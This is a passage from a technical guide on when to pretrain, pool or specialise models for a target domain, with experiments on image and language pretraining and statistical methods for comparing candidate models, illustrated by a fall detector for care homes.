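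The head then has to multiply those features by 4.5 to get the same output from them. A head with room for such large weights can also fit more of the noise in the labels, so it needs more examples. Suppose shared and private features matter equally for the target, and T is the number of datasets in the mixture. The leading terms of the error bounds for the two networks are then equal when the one with varied pretraining has

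(T + 1)² / (4T)

times as many target labels. That is 1.6 times as many for 4 datasets, 5.5 for 20 and 25.5 for 100. Since both bounds are only upper limits on the error, these ratios are a guide to the direction of the effect more than to its size.

Varied pretraining works better than pretraining on a single dataset for every target except that dataset. A network pretrained on one dataset doesn't learn the features specific to other datasets, and a head trained on its frozen features can't make up for that, however many labels it has. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites a more general proof, by Azizian and Hasan, that the choice of pretraining tasks involves a tradeoff between robustness to distribution shift and the number of examples a model needs for a particular task.

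The size of the representation also matters. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) analyses a linear model that compresses unlabelled data and then fits a regression to labelled data. With plentiful unlabelled data and few labels, the most compressed representation gives the lowest error. With little unlabelled data, the compression is less reliable and a larger representation generalises better.

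### One target and four pretraining mixtures

Shi and colleagues tested the argument on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs. They pretrained an 18-layer network on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes and takes some of its images from the same source. They then repeated the pretraining from random weights, adding house numbers to the data, then traffic signs, then 500,000 general photographs from ImageNet.

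As the mixture grew, average accuracy over all four pretraining datasets rose from 18.3% to 20.1%, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.5% to 76.4%. The average mostly reflects accuracy on ImageNet's general photographs, because it weights each dataset by its number of classes and ImageNet has 1,000 of the 1,063.

A more detailed set of results, which differ slightly from those headline figures, includes full fine-tuning. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 in percent:

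| Pretraining data | Head only, 500 labels | Head only, 50,000 labels | Whole network, 500 labels | Whole network, 50,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 80.6 | 88.4 | 68.7 | 93.6 |
| + house numbers | 77.8 | 85.2 | 66.0 | 93.4 |
| + traffic signs | 75.6 | 82.1 | 62.8 | 93.4 |
| + general photographs | 68.3 | 75.6 | 65.4 | 92.9 |

When the researchers trained only the head, varied pretraining lowered performance by about 12 points with 500 labels and 13 with 50,000. Under the theory, the gap should close as labels accumulate, because the private features are still there at a lower weight. The gap may have persisted because a network this small had dropped some of those features. Fine-tuning the whole network on all the labels nearly removed the gap, since training could rebuild the features. But with 500 labels, fine-tuning the whole network did worse for every mixture than training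 only the head, so a builder with few labels can't rely on it to undo a poor choice of pretraining data.

### When the trade-off disappears

The gap did close in a larger experiment. Shi and colleagues pretrained one network on the 76,000 ImageNet pictures of birds and another on all 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, birds included. They then trained heads to recognise 59 kinds of bird:

| Labelled bird pictures | Accuracy, pretrained on birds | Accuracy, pretrained on everything |
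|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76.0% | 58.8% |
| 1,000 | 81.4% | 69.4% |
| 2,000 | 82.9% | 79.7% |
| 4,000 | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| 8,000 | 84.7% | 85.9% |

With 500 labels, or about eight for each kind of bird, the network pretrained only on birds was 17 points more accurate than the general network. The general network needed roughly three times as many labels to reach the same accuracy, and it overtook the bird network between 4,000 and 8,000 labels. In the same experiment with vehicles, the specialised network's lead shrank from 4 points to 1 but never disappeared. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, however, the bird network's features gave an accuracy of only 41%, compared with 73% for the general network's.

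Narrow pretraining also loses its advantage when target-like images are scarce. When Shi and colleagues kept only a fifth of CINIC-10, adding house numbers and traffic signs still lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, but adding the general photographs raised it again. They suggest that the smaller sample no longer covered all the useful features and the photographs supplied some of the missing ones.

A builder who has only a general network can continue its contrastive training on unlabelled images from the target. In the model with shared and private features, this extra training increases the weight of the target's private features. For the network with the most varied pretraining, it raised head-only accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75.6% to 82.4%. With 1,000 labels, it closed the gap entirely on vehicles and by about a third on birds. This is probably the most useful result for a care home, because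 the extra training needs only video the home already records.

### Later tests on medical and satellite images

Most builders now start from much larger networks than those in the 2023 experiments. Recent comparisons don't consistently favour pretraining on data from the target's own field. *DINOv3* (2025) describes two networks with 7 billion parameters, one pretrained on web images and one on satellite images. On six tasks that required marking out areas such as fields and trees in images taken from above, the web network averaged 75.9 and the satellite network 75.0. The satellite network was better at measurement tasks such as estimating forest canopy height.

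*Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (2026) finds a much larger gap between two smaller networks from the same family. With a linear head on frozen features, the satellite network was 10.6 points less accurate than the web network at classifying aerial scenes in one dataset and 6.2 points less accurate in another. The researchers had already chosen the best way to read out the satellite network's features. A poorer choice lowered its accuracy on the first dataset by another 12 points but hardly affected the web network.

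These results don't refute the argument of Shi and colleagues, who compared target-like images with a mixture that contained those same images, whereas the web and satellite networks learned from different collections. The satellite images also all have a resolution of 0.6 metres per pixel, which may suit fine measurement better than recognising whole scenes. Data from the target's own field can therefore still be a poor match for the target task.

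Krones (2026), in *From pre-training to downstream performance*, shows how close the match may need to be. Krones pretrained a small transformer without labels on 100,000 images of one type, then fine-tuned all the versions on the same 75,312 labelled chest X-rays. Some versions began from random weights and others from weights already trained on ImageNet. These are AUROCs averaged over 14 findings:

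| Unlabelled pretraining images | From random weights | From ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.648 | 0.778 |
| Chest X-rays, same collection as the target | 0.802 | 0.811 |
| Chest X-rays, different collection | 0.797 | 0.804 |
| Retina scans | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.757 | 0.761 |

Further pretraining on chest X-rays gave better results than using the ImageNet weights unchanged, even when the X-rays came from another collection. Pretraining further on CT scans gave worse results than the unchanged weights, although CT scans show the same part of the body. Retina scans did slightly better than CT scans, so sharing an organ with the target mattered less than one might expect.

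The two columns are also nearly equal in every row except the first. The 1,000 epochs of pretraining were enough to erase most of the benefit of starting from ImageNet. A builder who continues pretraining on imperfectly matched data should therefore stop early or keep some general images in the mixture.

Network type mattered about as much as the choice of pretraining images. A standard convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and not on X-rays, scored 0.803. The transformers pretrained on X-rays had a clearer advantage at hospitals that supplied no training data. On images from Hanoi, the best of these transformers scored 0.914 and the convolutional network scored 0.852.

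Other medical tests suggest that general features work best on images that look somewhat like ordinary photographs. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) found that the general network sometimes matched medical ones on X-rays and CT scans, but did much worse on pathology slides, electron microscopy and PET scans. *Effective Feature Learning for 3D Medical Registration via Domain-Specialized DINO Pretraining* (2026) reports that features learned from 3D medical scans were better than general image features for aligning one scan with another.

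### Domain text in pretraining or kept for fine-tuning

Language-model developers with a small domain dataset usually pretrain on general text and save the domain text for fine-tuning. In March 2026, researchers tested whether the domain text is more useful if it is also included in pretraining. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words). In some runs, up to 5% of those tokens came from a domain dataset of 300 million tokens, so training made up to 33 passes through the dataset. They then fine-tuned every model on the domain dataset until loss on held-out domain text stopped falling.

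| Domain | Reduction in loss after fine-tuning | Reduction factor for pretraining tokens | Share of gap to a larger model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic music | 2.0% | 1.75 | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 | 23% |

The third column shows how many times fewer pretraining tokens the model with early domain text needed to match the other model's best loss. The larger model in the last column had 3 billion parameters and saw the domain text only in fine-tuning, and the smaller model beat it on proofs. Accuracy rose by up to 6 percentage points on mathematics questions and 4 on music theory, despite the seemingly small reductions in loss.

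Early mixing seems to work because it limits overfitting. A model fine-tuned only on domain text starts to memorise it after about five passes. Pretraining mixes the domain text with general text, so the model can see it many more times before overfitting. The model also needs less fine-tuning afterwards and forgets less of its general knowledge. Mixing general text into fine-tuning slowed overfitting but did not produce the same benefit.

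When the researchers cut the music dataset to 30 million and then 3 million tokens, early mixing still helped if pretraining was short, at 40 billion tokens. At 120 billion tokens and beyond, the benefit shrank and could turn into harm. Even if a 3-million-token dataset makes up only 0.1% of a 200-billion-token run, the model reads it about 67 times.

For the 30-million-token dataset, mixing in the music at 1% during only the last 20 billion tokens worked better than mixing it in at 0.1% from the beginning. Both give about seven passes over the dataset, so the number of repetitions can't be the whole explanation. For the 3-million-token dataset, even late mixing at 1% led to overfitting. The best share also depends on the length of pretraining. A 10% share gave the lowest loss in runs shorter than about 30 billion tokens, and 2% to 5% was best at 200 billion.

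Early mixing helped more when general pretraining had covered less of what the target needed. In a separate test on English-to-Japanese translation, cutting the Japanese share of the pretraining text from 10% to 0.1% raised the benefit of early mixing from about 2% to 5%. But five measures of dataset similarity disagreed about which of the three domains was closest to general text. Only the loss after ordinary fine-tuning ranked the benefits correctly, and measuring it requires fine-tuning the model first.

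Few developers can repeat pretraining for a single target. The researchers estimate that a specialised 1-billion-parameter model becomes cheaper overall than a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter one only after processing about a trillion tokens in use. A developer with several target domains must also decide how to divide a computing budget between general pretraining, which benefits every domain, and specialised stages, which each benefit one. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) examines this choice.

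### Features that fine-tuning may not be able to add

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, give a theoretical reason for mixing domain data into pretraining. They analyse a two-layer linear network trained in three stages, first on general data, then on a domain and finally on another task. They prove that the network learns features active only in the domain data if pretraining includes enough of that data, and otherwise never learns them, even during later training on the domain.

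A network with one input x and two weights a and b shows why. Its output is abx, and the correct output is x. The update to each weight is proportional to the other weight. If both weights are zero when domain training begins, neither can change. If both are 0.1, each makes the other grow, and their product soon approaches 1.

A small amount of domain data in pretraining can be enough. Linear networks learn strong features first, and a feature's effective strength is its strength in the domain multiplied by the domain's share of the mixture. A feature with strength 50 in a domain that makes up 2% of the mixture therefore has an effective strength of 1. If that is above the minimum strength the network can learn in the available time, the network learns the feature.

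A network that lacks features specific to the domain can still adapt by changing the features it uses for everything else. It then does worse on general data, and later training on another task overwrites what it learned about the domain. Features that are active only in the domain are not overwritten, because training on the other task does not update them.

"Never" applies only when the weights are exactly zero. In the example, if both weights start at 0.01, their product still reaches one half, but takes about twice as long as it does from 0.1. Boursier and Flammarion's proof that fine-tuning can teach a non-linear network a new feature is another reason not to take the theorem literally. For real networks, a more plausible reading is that features missing from pretraining are slow to add and take a lot of compute.

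Feng and colleagues' experiments support the part of the theory about forgetting. They pretrained language models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on web text, trained them on music or instructions, and then fine-tuned them on something else. In the smaller models, adding up to one full pass through the music dataset to pretraining made almost no difference to the loss on music immediately after the later music training. But after fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with early exposure had lost less of what they had learned about music.

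The lack of an immediate benefit seems to conflict with the March results. The number of passes through the domain data may explain the difference, since Feng and colleagues allowed at most one in pretraining and the March experiments used up to 33. When Feng and colleagues allowed only one pass in total across both stages, saving all the music for the second stage gave the lowest loss on music at first, but after the chemistry stage the loss was lowest if some of the music had gone into pretraining.

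A company that trains one fall detector and lets each home fine-tune it has the same three stages. An evaluation before delivery might therefore not reveal that some candidate models will lose more of their ability to detect falls than others after fine-tuning. To find out, the company would have to fine-tune each candidate on data from a trial home and test it again on falls from elsewhere.

### When to add specialised data, and how much

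Many developers use a compromise called midtraining, which mixes specialised data into the general data partway through pretraining. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) trained language models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, added one of five kinds of specialised data, and then fine-tuned the models on four tasks.

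Midtraining helped much only when its data closely matched the target task. For the largest model, midtraining with 20% code reduced the loss on Python programs after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888. With the other four mixtures, the loss was 2.174 or 2.175. Midtraining with 12% mathematics reduced the loss on mathematical word problems from 0.942 to 0.851, while code reduced it only to 0.927. No mixture made much difference to science questions or general instructions.

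Liu and colleagues predicted these gains well with a simple measure that compares how often each token occurs in the specialised, general and fine-tuning data. Mixtures tended to help more when they matched the fine-tuning data more closely than the general data did, with a correlation of 0.87 for the smallest models. Similar measures were less successful across different domains in the March experiments, so they are best used to discard obvious mismatches.

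Midtraining also beat switching entirely to specialised data. For the model with 160 million parameters, the loss on Python was 2.314 with general pretraining alone, 2.219 after a late switch to pure code and 2.134 with the 20% mixture. Liu and colleagues conclude that keeping general data in the mix helps. However, the mixture started after about 13 billion tokens and the switch to pure code after 83 billion, so the earlier start could account for some or all of the advantage.

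The timing experiments suggest that it matters when code enters pretraining. An 80% share of code gave the lowest loss when code entered early, but was much worse than a 10% share when code entered after 105 billion tokens. Raising the share didn't make up for a late start. Models that got 10% code starting at 42 billion tokens did better than models that got 30% starting at 84 billion, even though the models that started later read more code in total, about 13 billion tokens compared with about 9 billion.

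Liu and colleagues suggest that networks become less able to adapt as training proceeds. Their learning rate also fell during each run, so the later a code example appeared, the less it could change the model. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who continues training a finished model, because they can raise the learning rate again but can't restore lost flexibility so easily. The timing experiments used only the 70-million- and 160-million-parameter models, which is another reason not to copy the exact percentages.

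### Retraining the head for a single test point

Specialisation can go as far as a separate model for each prediction. In *Specialization after Generalization*, Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) study test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on examples similar to the one it is about to classify. These examples come from its original training set and add no new information, so any improvement must come from using the model's limited capacity differently.

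Training a new linear head for each ImageNet test picture, using only the 50 training pictures with the most similar features, raised accuracy from 78.33% to 79.39% on the original features. On simplified features, which matched the paper's theory more closely, accuracy rose from 71.26% to 72.56%. Both gains removed about 5% of the errors.

They attribute this to the network having to represent many more concepts than it has features. Their main experiment represented each picture with 512 features, and a second network trained to break those features into concepts used 4,096 concepts. Several concepts therefore share each feature, and a single head can't give all of them the right meaning. This resembles the pooled language classifier whose shared weight had the wrong sign for isiXhosa. A local head has far fewer concepts to separate, since about 40 were enough to classify the 50 pictures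 near a test point.

In a simple case that they analyse, the features are random mixtures of the concepts. A global head then has an expected squared error of 1 − d₂/d₁, where d₂ is the number of features and d₁ is the number of concepts. On this scale, always predicting zero gives an error of 1. With 512 features and 4,096 concepts, the global head's error would be 0.875. The error falls to zero as the number of features approaches the number of concepts, which leaves nothing for a local head to improve.

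Consistent with this account, the benefit of test-time training shrank as networks grew, on both images and text. The text experiments used Qwen2.5 language models with up to 7 billion parameters, the largest the researchers could retrain. The head was noisy when the neighbourhood had too few examples, and had to handle irrelevant concepts when it had too many. Adding source data involves a similar trade-off, because it reduces variance but adds bias.

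Local heads are less accurate than a global head beyond the inputs they were trained for. Ten of the ImageNet heads averaged 77.0% on the whole test set, against 78.3% for the global head. Heads trained on the neighbours of single handwritten digits averaged 36%, against 98.6% for the global one. The method also requires a search and a training run for every input. A camera that scores a window every five seconds would need 17,280 new heads a day, so it would make more sense for a care home to train one head for the building or one for each room.

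### Pretraining for one building

A care-home camera only has to work in one building. In *Multimodality as Supervision*, Singh, Garjani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network pretrained on unlabelled data from the place of use can replace one pretrained on internet images. For each test space, a small group of rooms or houses, they collected images, pretrained a network on them to predict one type of data from another, such as depth from colour, and then fine-tuned it on labelled images from other buildings.

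The table shows how well the networks marked out objects in new images of the test space, measured as the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions. DINOv2 and 4M-21 are general networks pretrained on large collections from the internet.

| Pretraining | Photographed rooms | Rendered scans of rooms | Simulated houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 9.2 | 28.6 |
| 4M-21 | 27.6 | 26.3 | 53.2 |
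| DINOv2 | 30.6 | 26.7 | 54.5 |
| Test space, from random weights | 34.5 | 32.9 | 60.9 |
| 4M-21, then test space | 36.4 | 34.5 | 60.6 |

The specialised networks still depended indirectly on internet data, because their pretraining data included the outputs of several general networks that Singh and colleagues ran on images of the test space. They therefore learned a local version of what the general networks had already learned. Specialised networks pretrained only on physical sensor data and simple calculations from it did much better than networks with no pretraining, but worse than DINOv2.

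Continuing to pretrain 4M-21 on the test space gave the best results on both sets of real rooms. This agrees with the gains that Shi and colleagues got from continuing contrastive training on target images. For a team with unlabelled video and a general network's weights, continued pretraining is more practical than starting from random weights. Specialising can also reduce the computing needed per image, since a small specialised network outperformed general ones that need four times as much. But each building would need its own pretraining.

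A network pretrained on the test house did better there than networks pretrained on as many as 3,000 other simulated houses, all generated in the same way. Even a very large pool of video from other care homes may therefore leave room for improvement.

The specialised network does worse in new places. Singh and colleagues kept the total number of pretraining images fixed and drew them from more and more houses. Accuracy rose in 100 unseen houses and fell in the original one. Each added house meant fewer images of the original, so a company that adds homes and keeps all its video might lose less accuracy. A home that moves to a new building or refurbishes the old one will probably have to repeat the pretraining or go back to the general network.

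## Comparing the candidates on the target and deciding

The formulas and experiments so far suggest which model a builder should expect to do best. Testing the candidates on the target's own data can confirm or overturn that expectation if the test is large enough. The comparison has seven steps:

1. Define the target, choose a metric and decide how large a difference would be worth acting on.
2. Set aside target test data, keeping each person, site or recording entirely on one side of the split.
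3. Score the unadapted pooled model on the test data.
4. Train target-only, source-initialised and weighted candidates at two or three label budgets, with several random draws of labels at each.
5. Fit a learning curve to each candidate's scores and project the crossover point.
6. Choose a model. The smaller the test set, the more the choice should depend on the estimated shift.
7. Set the date or the number of labels at which to repeat the comparison.

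### Defining the target and splitting the data

How narrow the target should be isn't always obvious. *Against reflexive recalibration* notes that researchers often recommend adjusting clinical models to "local needs" without agreeing on what counts as local. Patients in London probably differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris. For a fall detector, the target could be one room, one home or all of a company's homes. A narrower target is more uniform but has fewer labels.

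The split has to match how the company will use the model. If the detector will watch the same residents next year, the test clips should come from later dates than the training clips. If it will go into new homes, whole homes should be in the test set. In one of Ryu and Jung's nine collections, eight cameras film each scene at once. Splitting those clips at random would leave almost every test clip with another view of the same scene in the training data, so Ryu and Jung kept all views of a scene together.

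Staff should also label some video that raised no alarm. If they review only alarms, the falls the detector missed never enter the test set, so its measured recall is 100% whatever its real recall.

### How many test examples a comparison needs

When two models score the same test clips, the only informative clips are those on which exactly one model is right. Let ψ be the share of such clips and δ the difference in accuracy. Score a clip +1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. As *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) shows, this score has a mean of δ and a mean square of ψ, so its variance is ψ − δ². For an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a builder needs about

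n = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

test examples. A two-point difference between models that disagree on 10% of clips takes about 1,960. The table gives the number for other cases.

| Difference in accuracy | Disagree on 5% | Disagree on 10% | Disagree on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,850 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 5 points | 150 | 310 | 630 |

If each model had its own separate test set, detecting the difference between 85% and 87% accuracy would take about 4,700 examples per model.

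The usual test for paired results is McNemar's, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends over comparing two proportions. It uses only the cases where the models disagree and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. Suppose two detectors disagree on 20 of 200 test clips, with the first right on 13 and the second on 7. The first is three percentage points more accurate, but a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven 26% of the time.

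Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimate in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that, when two models disagree on 10% of examples, the chance of detecting a two-point difference between them is about 25% with 500 test examples and nearly 80% with 2,000. They also warn that small tests exaggerate the differences they do detect. With 500 examples and 50 disagreements, McNemar's exact test requires a split of at least 33 to 17, a measured difference of 3.2 points, so a true difference of two points can reach significance only if it is overestimated. On a popular sentiment test with 1,821 examples, they estimated that improvements of about one point could be reliably detected, but the papers that claimed a new record on it had improved the score by 0.57 points on average.

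Suppose one model is two points better than the other, and the two disagree on 10% of clips. With 40 test clips, the worse model scores higher about a quarter of the time and ties about a fifth of the time. The builder can combine such a weak result with what they already believe by updating the odds. The better model wins 60% of the disagreements, so each extra disagreement that a model wins multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the shift estimate and earlier experiments make source initialisation a 4 to 1 favourite, and the target-only model leads by two clips, the odds are still 1.8 to 1 for source initialisation. The target-only model would need to lead by four clips to become the favourite. With 2,000 test clips, the better model would lead by about 40 clips on average, and the earlier odds would hardly matter.

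All these numbers are for independent test examples. If each resident supplies ten clips and the scores of clips from the same resident have a correlation of 0.2, the test needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many clips.

Rare events make testing harder still. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 events and 100 non-events for estimating AUROC, and 200 of each for checking whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. They consider this only a starting point and recommend calculating the sample size needed for each model. They simulated testing an accurate model on samples of 100 patients, about 43 of whom had the outcome. Across these tests, the estimated risk for patients with a predicted risk below 5% ranged from 0% to about 30%. A single care home films too few falls for such a test, but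 a company with many similar homes can combine their test clips.

### Dividing scarce labels between training and testing

If a home has twenty labelled falls, keeping ten for testing lowers accuracy only slightly. Going from ten to twenty clips per class raised the mean AUROC of Ryu and Jung's six source-initialised detectors by only 0.003 to 0.021. But with ten test falls and plenty of non-falls, an AUROC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the test can reveal that a detector fails completely but can't show which of two good ones is better.

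Cross-validation makes better use of the labels. The builder divides the residents into five groups, trains on four, tests on the fifth and repeats this until every group has been the test set. Each label then contributes to the test, and the final model can train on all of them. The scores come from models trained on about 80% of the labels. Those models share most of their training data, so the usual margins of error are too narrow.

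Choosing settings also uses up labels. Ryu and Jung avoided this at their small label budgets by fixing the number of updates in advance. They point out that a new site would need validation labels as well as training labels to choose between a source-initialised and a target-only model.

If labels are plentiful, the builder can take the test size from the table and train on the rest. Suppose a model's error above its eventual limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training labels. If that excess error is 2 points with 4,000 labels, it is about 2.8 points with 2,000. After choosing a model, the builder can add the test labels to the training set, but must then collect new ones for the next comparison.

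### Projecting the crossover from learning curves

A learning curve shows how a score F rises with the number of training labels n. Vangala and colleagues fitted the common form

F(n) = a − b n^(−c),

where a is the score that the model approaches with unlimited labels, b sets how far below it the model starts and c sets how fast it catches up. The projected crossover is where the target-only curve meets the pooled one. A curve with three unknowns needs at least three budgets. With only two, a builder can set c to 0.5 and fit the rest.

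The draws of labels should be nested, as Ryu and Jung's were, so that each set of ten clips contains the set of five. Otherwise, part of the difference between budgets comes from drawing different clips. Three candidates, three budgets and three draws make 27 training runs, which take little compute for a small model. Vangala and colleagues ran their whole study in about two and a half hours.

Projections beyond the measured budgets can be badly wrong. Oromo news articles are an example:

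| Oromo classifier | 100 labels | 400 labels | 1,128 labels, projected | 1,128 labels, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target labels alone | 0.532 | 0.634 | 0.675 | 0.812 |
| Pooled with other languages | 0.619 | 0.712 | 0.750 | 0.794 |

The projections use the scores at 100 and 400 labels with c set to 0.5. The classifier trained on Oromo alone had caught up with the pooled classifier by 1,128 labels, where its small lead is within the noise, but the projected curves keep the pooled classifier ahead indefinitely. Even a fit to the whole curve can be inaccurate. For Amharic news, the fitted curve reached 95% of the final score at 181 labels, whereas the measured score first did so at 400, though Vangala and colleagues had no measurements between 200 and 400. It is safer to project no further than twice the largest measured budget and to use the result mainly to decide when to compare again.

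### Errors that make the wrong model win

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The same person or event is in both training and test data | Scores fall sharply when the builder holds out whole people or recordings |
| The builder chose the sources using the test labels | The advantage shrinks on new target data |
| The target-only model is poorly tuned | A new learning rate or a simple linear model beats it easily |
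| One candidate had more training time | The other was still improving when its training stopped |
| The threshold is still at its old value | Accuracy changes a lot while AUROC hardly moves |
| The average hides a failing site | One site scores far below the rest |
| Staff labelled only the alarms | Recall is near 100%, but the incident log lists falls that raised no alarm |

Choosing sources by their test scores favours those that scored well by chance. If five source mixtures are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 0.03, the highest score will be about 0.035 too high on average. When Ryu and Jung trained one detector on five different mixtures of 120 clips, a different mixture came first on each of three targets. Scores on one target ranged from 0.604 to 0.803, but all of that target's test clips came from a single recording group.

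The target-only model should get as much tuning as the other candidates, in keeping with Wang and colleagues' definition of negative transfer. Training time is harder to equalise, because a model that starts further from the target needs more updates. It is fairest to compare the candidates twice, once after the same number of updates and once after each has stopped improving.

A good model can score badly if it keeps an old threshold. Resetting the threshold using only unlabelled target scores raised the mean balanced accuracy of LLaVA, one of Ryu and Jung's detectors, by 0.118 before any training on falls. That is nearly three times the gain from source initialisation for the same detector at five clips per class. Each candidate should therefore get its own threshold, set without the test labels.

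An average can also hide a poor result on one dataset. Without target labels, Qwen had a mean AUROC of 0.912 but scored 0.736 on AI-Hub's outdoor security camera footage. Training on all of AI-Hub's training clips raised the AI-Hub score only to 0.80. A company with similar cameras should expect a result closer to the AI-Hub score than to the average.

### Local testing in hospitals

Hospitals already carry out parts of this procedure as local validation. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that good results at a few other hospitals don't establish that a model will work at the next one. They recommend testing it at every site before use and again at regular intervals. A hospital can first run the model in silent mode, recording its predictions and comparing them with what happened, without acting on them. It can then also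 use the data from this period to fine-tune the model.

*External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* reports on models that predict which hospitalised children will need intensive care. Versions trained on data from many hospitals did well on independent data from many hospitals but much worse at one hospital. Models built by the same method from that hospital's own data did very well. The researchers think this is probably because a child's move to intensive care depends on free beds, staffing and local protocols as well as on illness. This is concept shift, since the same patient would get a different label at another hospital.

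In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an association of health systems and technology companies, issued guidance that recommends local testing. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* advises hospitals to ask vendors whether they will tune or validate a tool on a representative local sample. It also recommends more frequent checks for tools that influence clinical decisions, and an unscheduled check after a vendor changes the model. A voluntary certification followed in 2026. It covers a hospital's practices, not individual AI products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

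Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 82% of US hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 reported evaluating the accuracy of at least some models, and 71% reported doing so for all or most. After launch, 79% monitored at least some models and 58% monitored all or most. A hospital can't learn from an accuracy check alone whether a model trained on its own patients would do better, so the check covers only the third of the seven steps.

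### When to repeat the comparison

It is sensible to compare the candidates again whenever the number of target labels has doubled, because learning curves flatten and smaller increases rarely change the ranking. New cameras, a new labelling rule or an updated source model are also reasons to repeat the comparison. If performance drops suddenly, the equipment should be checked before retraining, since a model retrained on video from a dirty lens may do worse once the lens is clean.

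Some teams try a retrained model on part of the incoming data before replacing the old one. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a policy with such a trial on 13 data streams. When retraining was penalised no more heavily than a single prediction error, dropping the trial improved the overall result on 11 of them. A trial guards against bad updates but also delays good ones, and a home with 20 falls a year would need a long trial to record enough falls to judge the new model. Keeping the old model available is a simple precaution with or without a trial.

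### An invented case with 0, 40 and 2,000 labels

Every number in this example is invented. A company runs 60 care homes with 50 beds each, and cameras in each home record 20 falls a year. The company reserves 10 homes for testing. In the other 50, staff label every fall and an equal number of non-falls. The metric is the share of falls that a detector catches at an agreed false-alarm rate.

The company has no target labels on the first day. It installs the pooled model because plain pooling did as well as any other method when each public collection was left out in turn. Staff relabel 50 public clips by the company's own definition and disagree with the original label on only one, so there is little sign of concept shift. The shift in the inputs is large, since a classifier separates public clips from the homes' clips with 5% error.

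After a week the company has 40 labels, 20 of them for falls. The ten test homes have filmed only about four falls, so the company cross-validates on all 20. The unadapted model catches 10, the source-initialised model 12 and the target-only model 6. The first two models disagree on four falls, of which the source-initialised model catches three and the unadapted model one. Four tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 62% of the time, so this is too little evidence to choose between them. But in Ryu and Jung's experiments, source initialisation beat both alternatives at twenty clips per class, and the company's shift is of a similar kind. The company therefore chooses the source-initialised model and sets a new threshold.

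After six months there are 1,000 labels, and the test homes have filmed 100 falls. The company trains three candidates at three budgets:

| Candidate | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-only | 65% | 75% | 81% | 0.97 − 5/√n |
| Source-initialised | 75% | 79% | 82% | 0.88 − 2/√n |
| Weighted pool | 73% | 76% | 78% | 0.83 − 1.6/√n |

The first two curves cross where 3/√n = 0.09, at about 1,100 labels. With only 100 test falls, 81% and 82% are effectively tied. The company keeps its model and plans the next comparison for 2,000 labels.

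Six months later, the target-only model catches 175 of 200 test falls and the source-initialised model catches 166. They disagree on 21 falls, and the target-only model catches 15 of those. Twenty-one flips of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 8% of the time, so the test alone is not conclusive. But the result agrees with the projection, so the company switches to the target-only model.

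The exception is a test home with ceiling-mounted cameras, where the target-only model detects 9 of 20 falls and the source-initialised one detects 14. With ten homes in the test, one such result could easily be chance. Keeping the old model in that home has little downside, so the company does that while it labels more video from ceiling cameras. It will compare the models again at 4,000 labels.

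### A decision table

The shift is small if a source-trained model does about as well on the target as on source datasets left out of its training. Without target labels, a builder has to judge the size of the shift from the inputs and the label definitions. The table has no column for label shift because the same correction for class frequencies applies at every budget.

The label counts come mainly from a linear text classifier and from fall detectors that started from large pretrained networks. A network trained from scratch would probably need more labels at each stage. The cells marked "experiments" are based on results from a few fields, and those marked "theory" on calculations in simplified models. If the test set is large enough, its result should override the table. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' advice to train both kinds of model and deploy the better one.

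| Target labels | Small shift | Large shift in inputs | Large concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pooled model (experiments) | Pooled model, while collecting labels (experiments) | Pooled model only after relabelling the sources by the target's rule (theory) |
| About 10 to 50 | Pooled model with a new threshold (experiments) | Source-initialised model (experiments) | Source-trained features with a new head, compared with a target-only model (theory) |
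| A few hundred | Source-initialised model (experiments) | Source-initialised model (experiments) or a pool with low source weights (theory) | Target-only model, or a shared trunk with a separate head (theory) |
| Thousands | Whichever is cheapest to run, since scores should be close (experiments) | Source-initialised or target-only model, whichever tests better (experiments) | Target-only model (experiments) |
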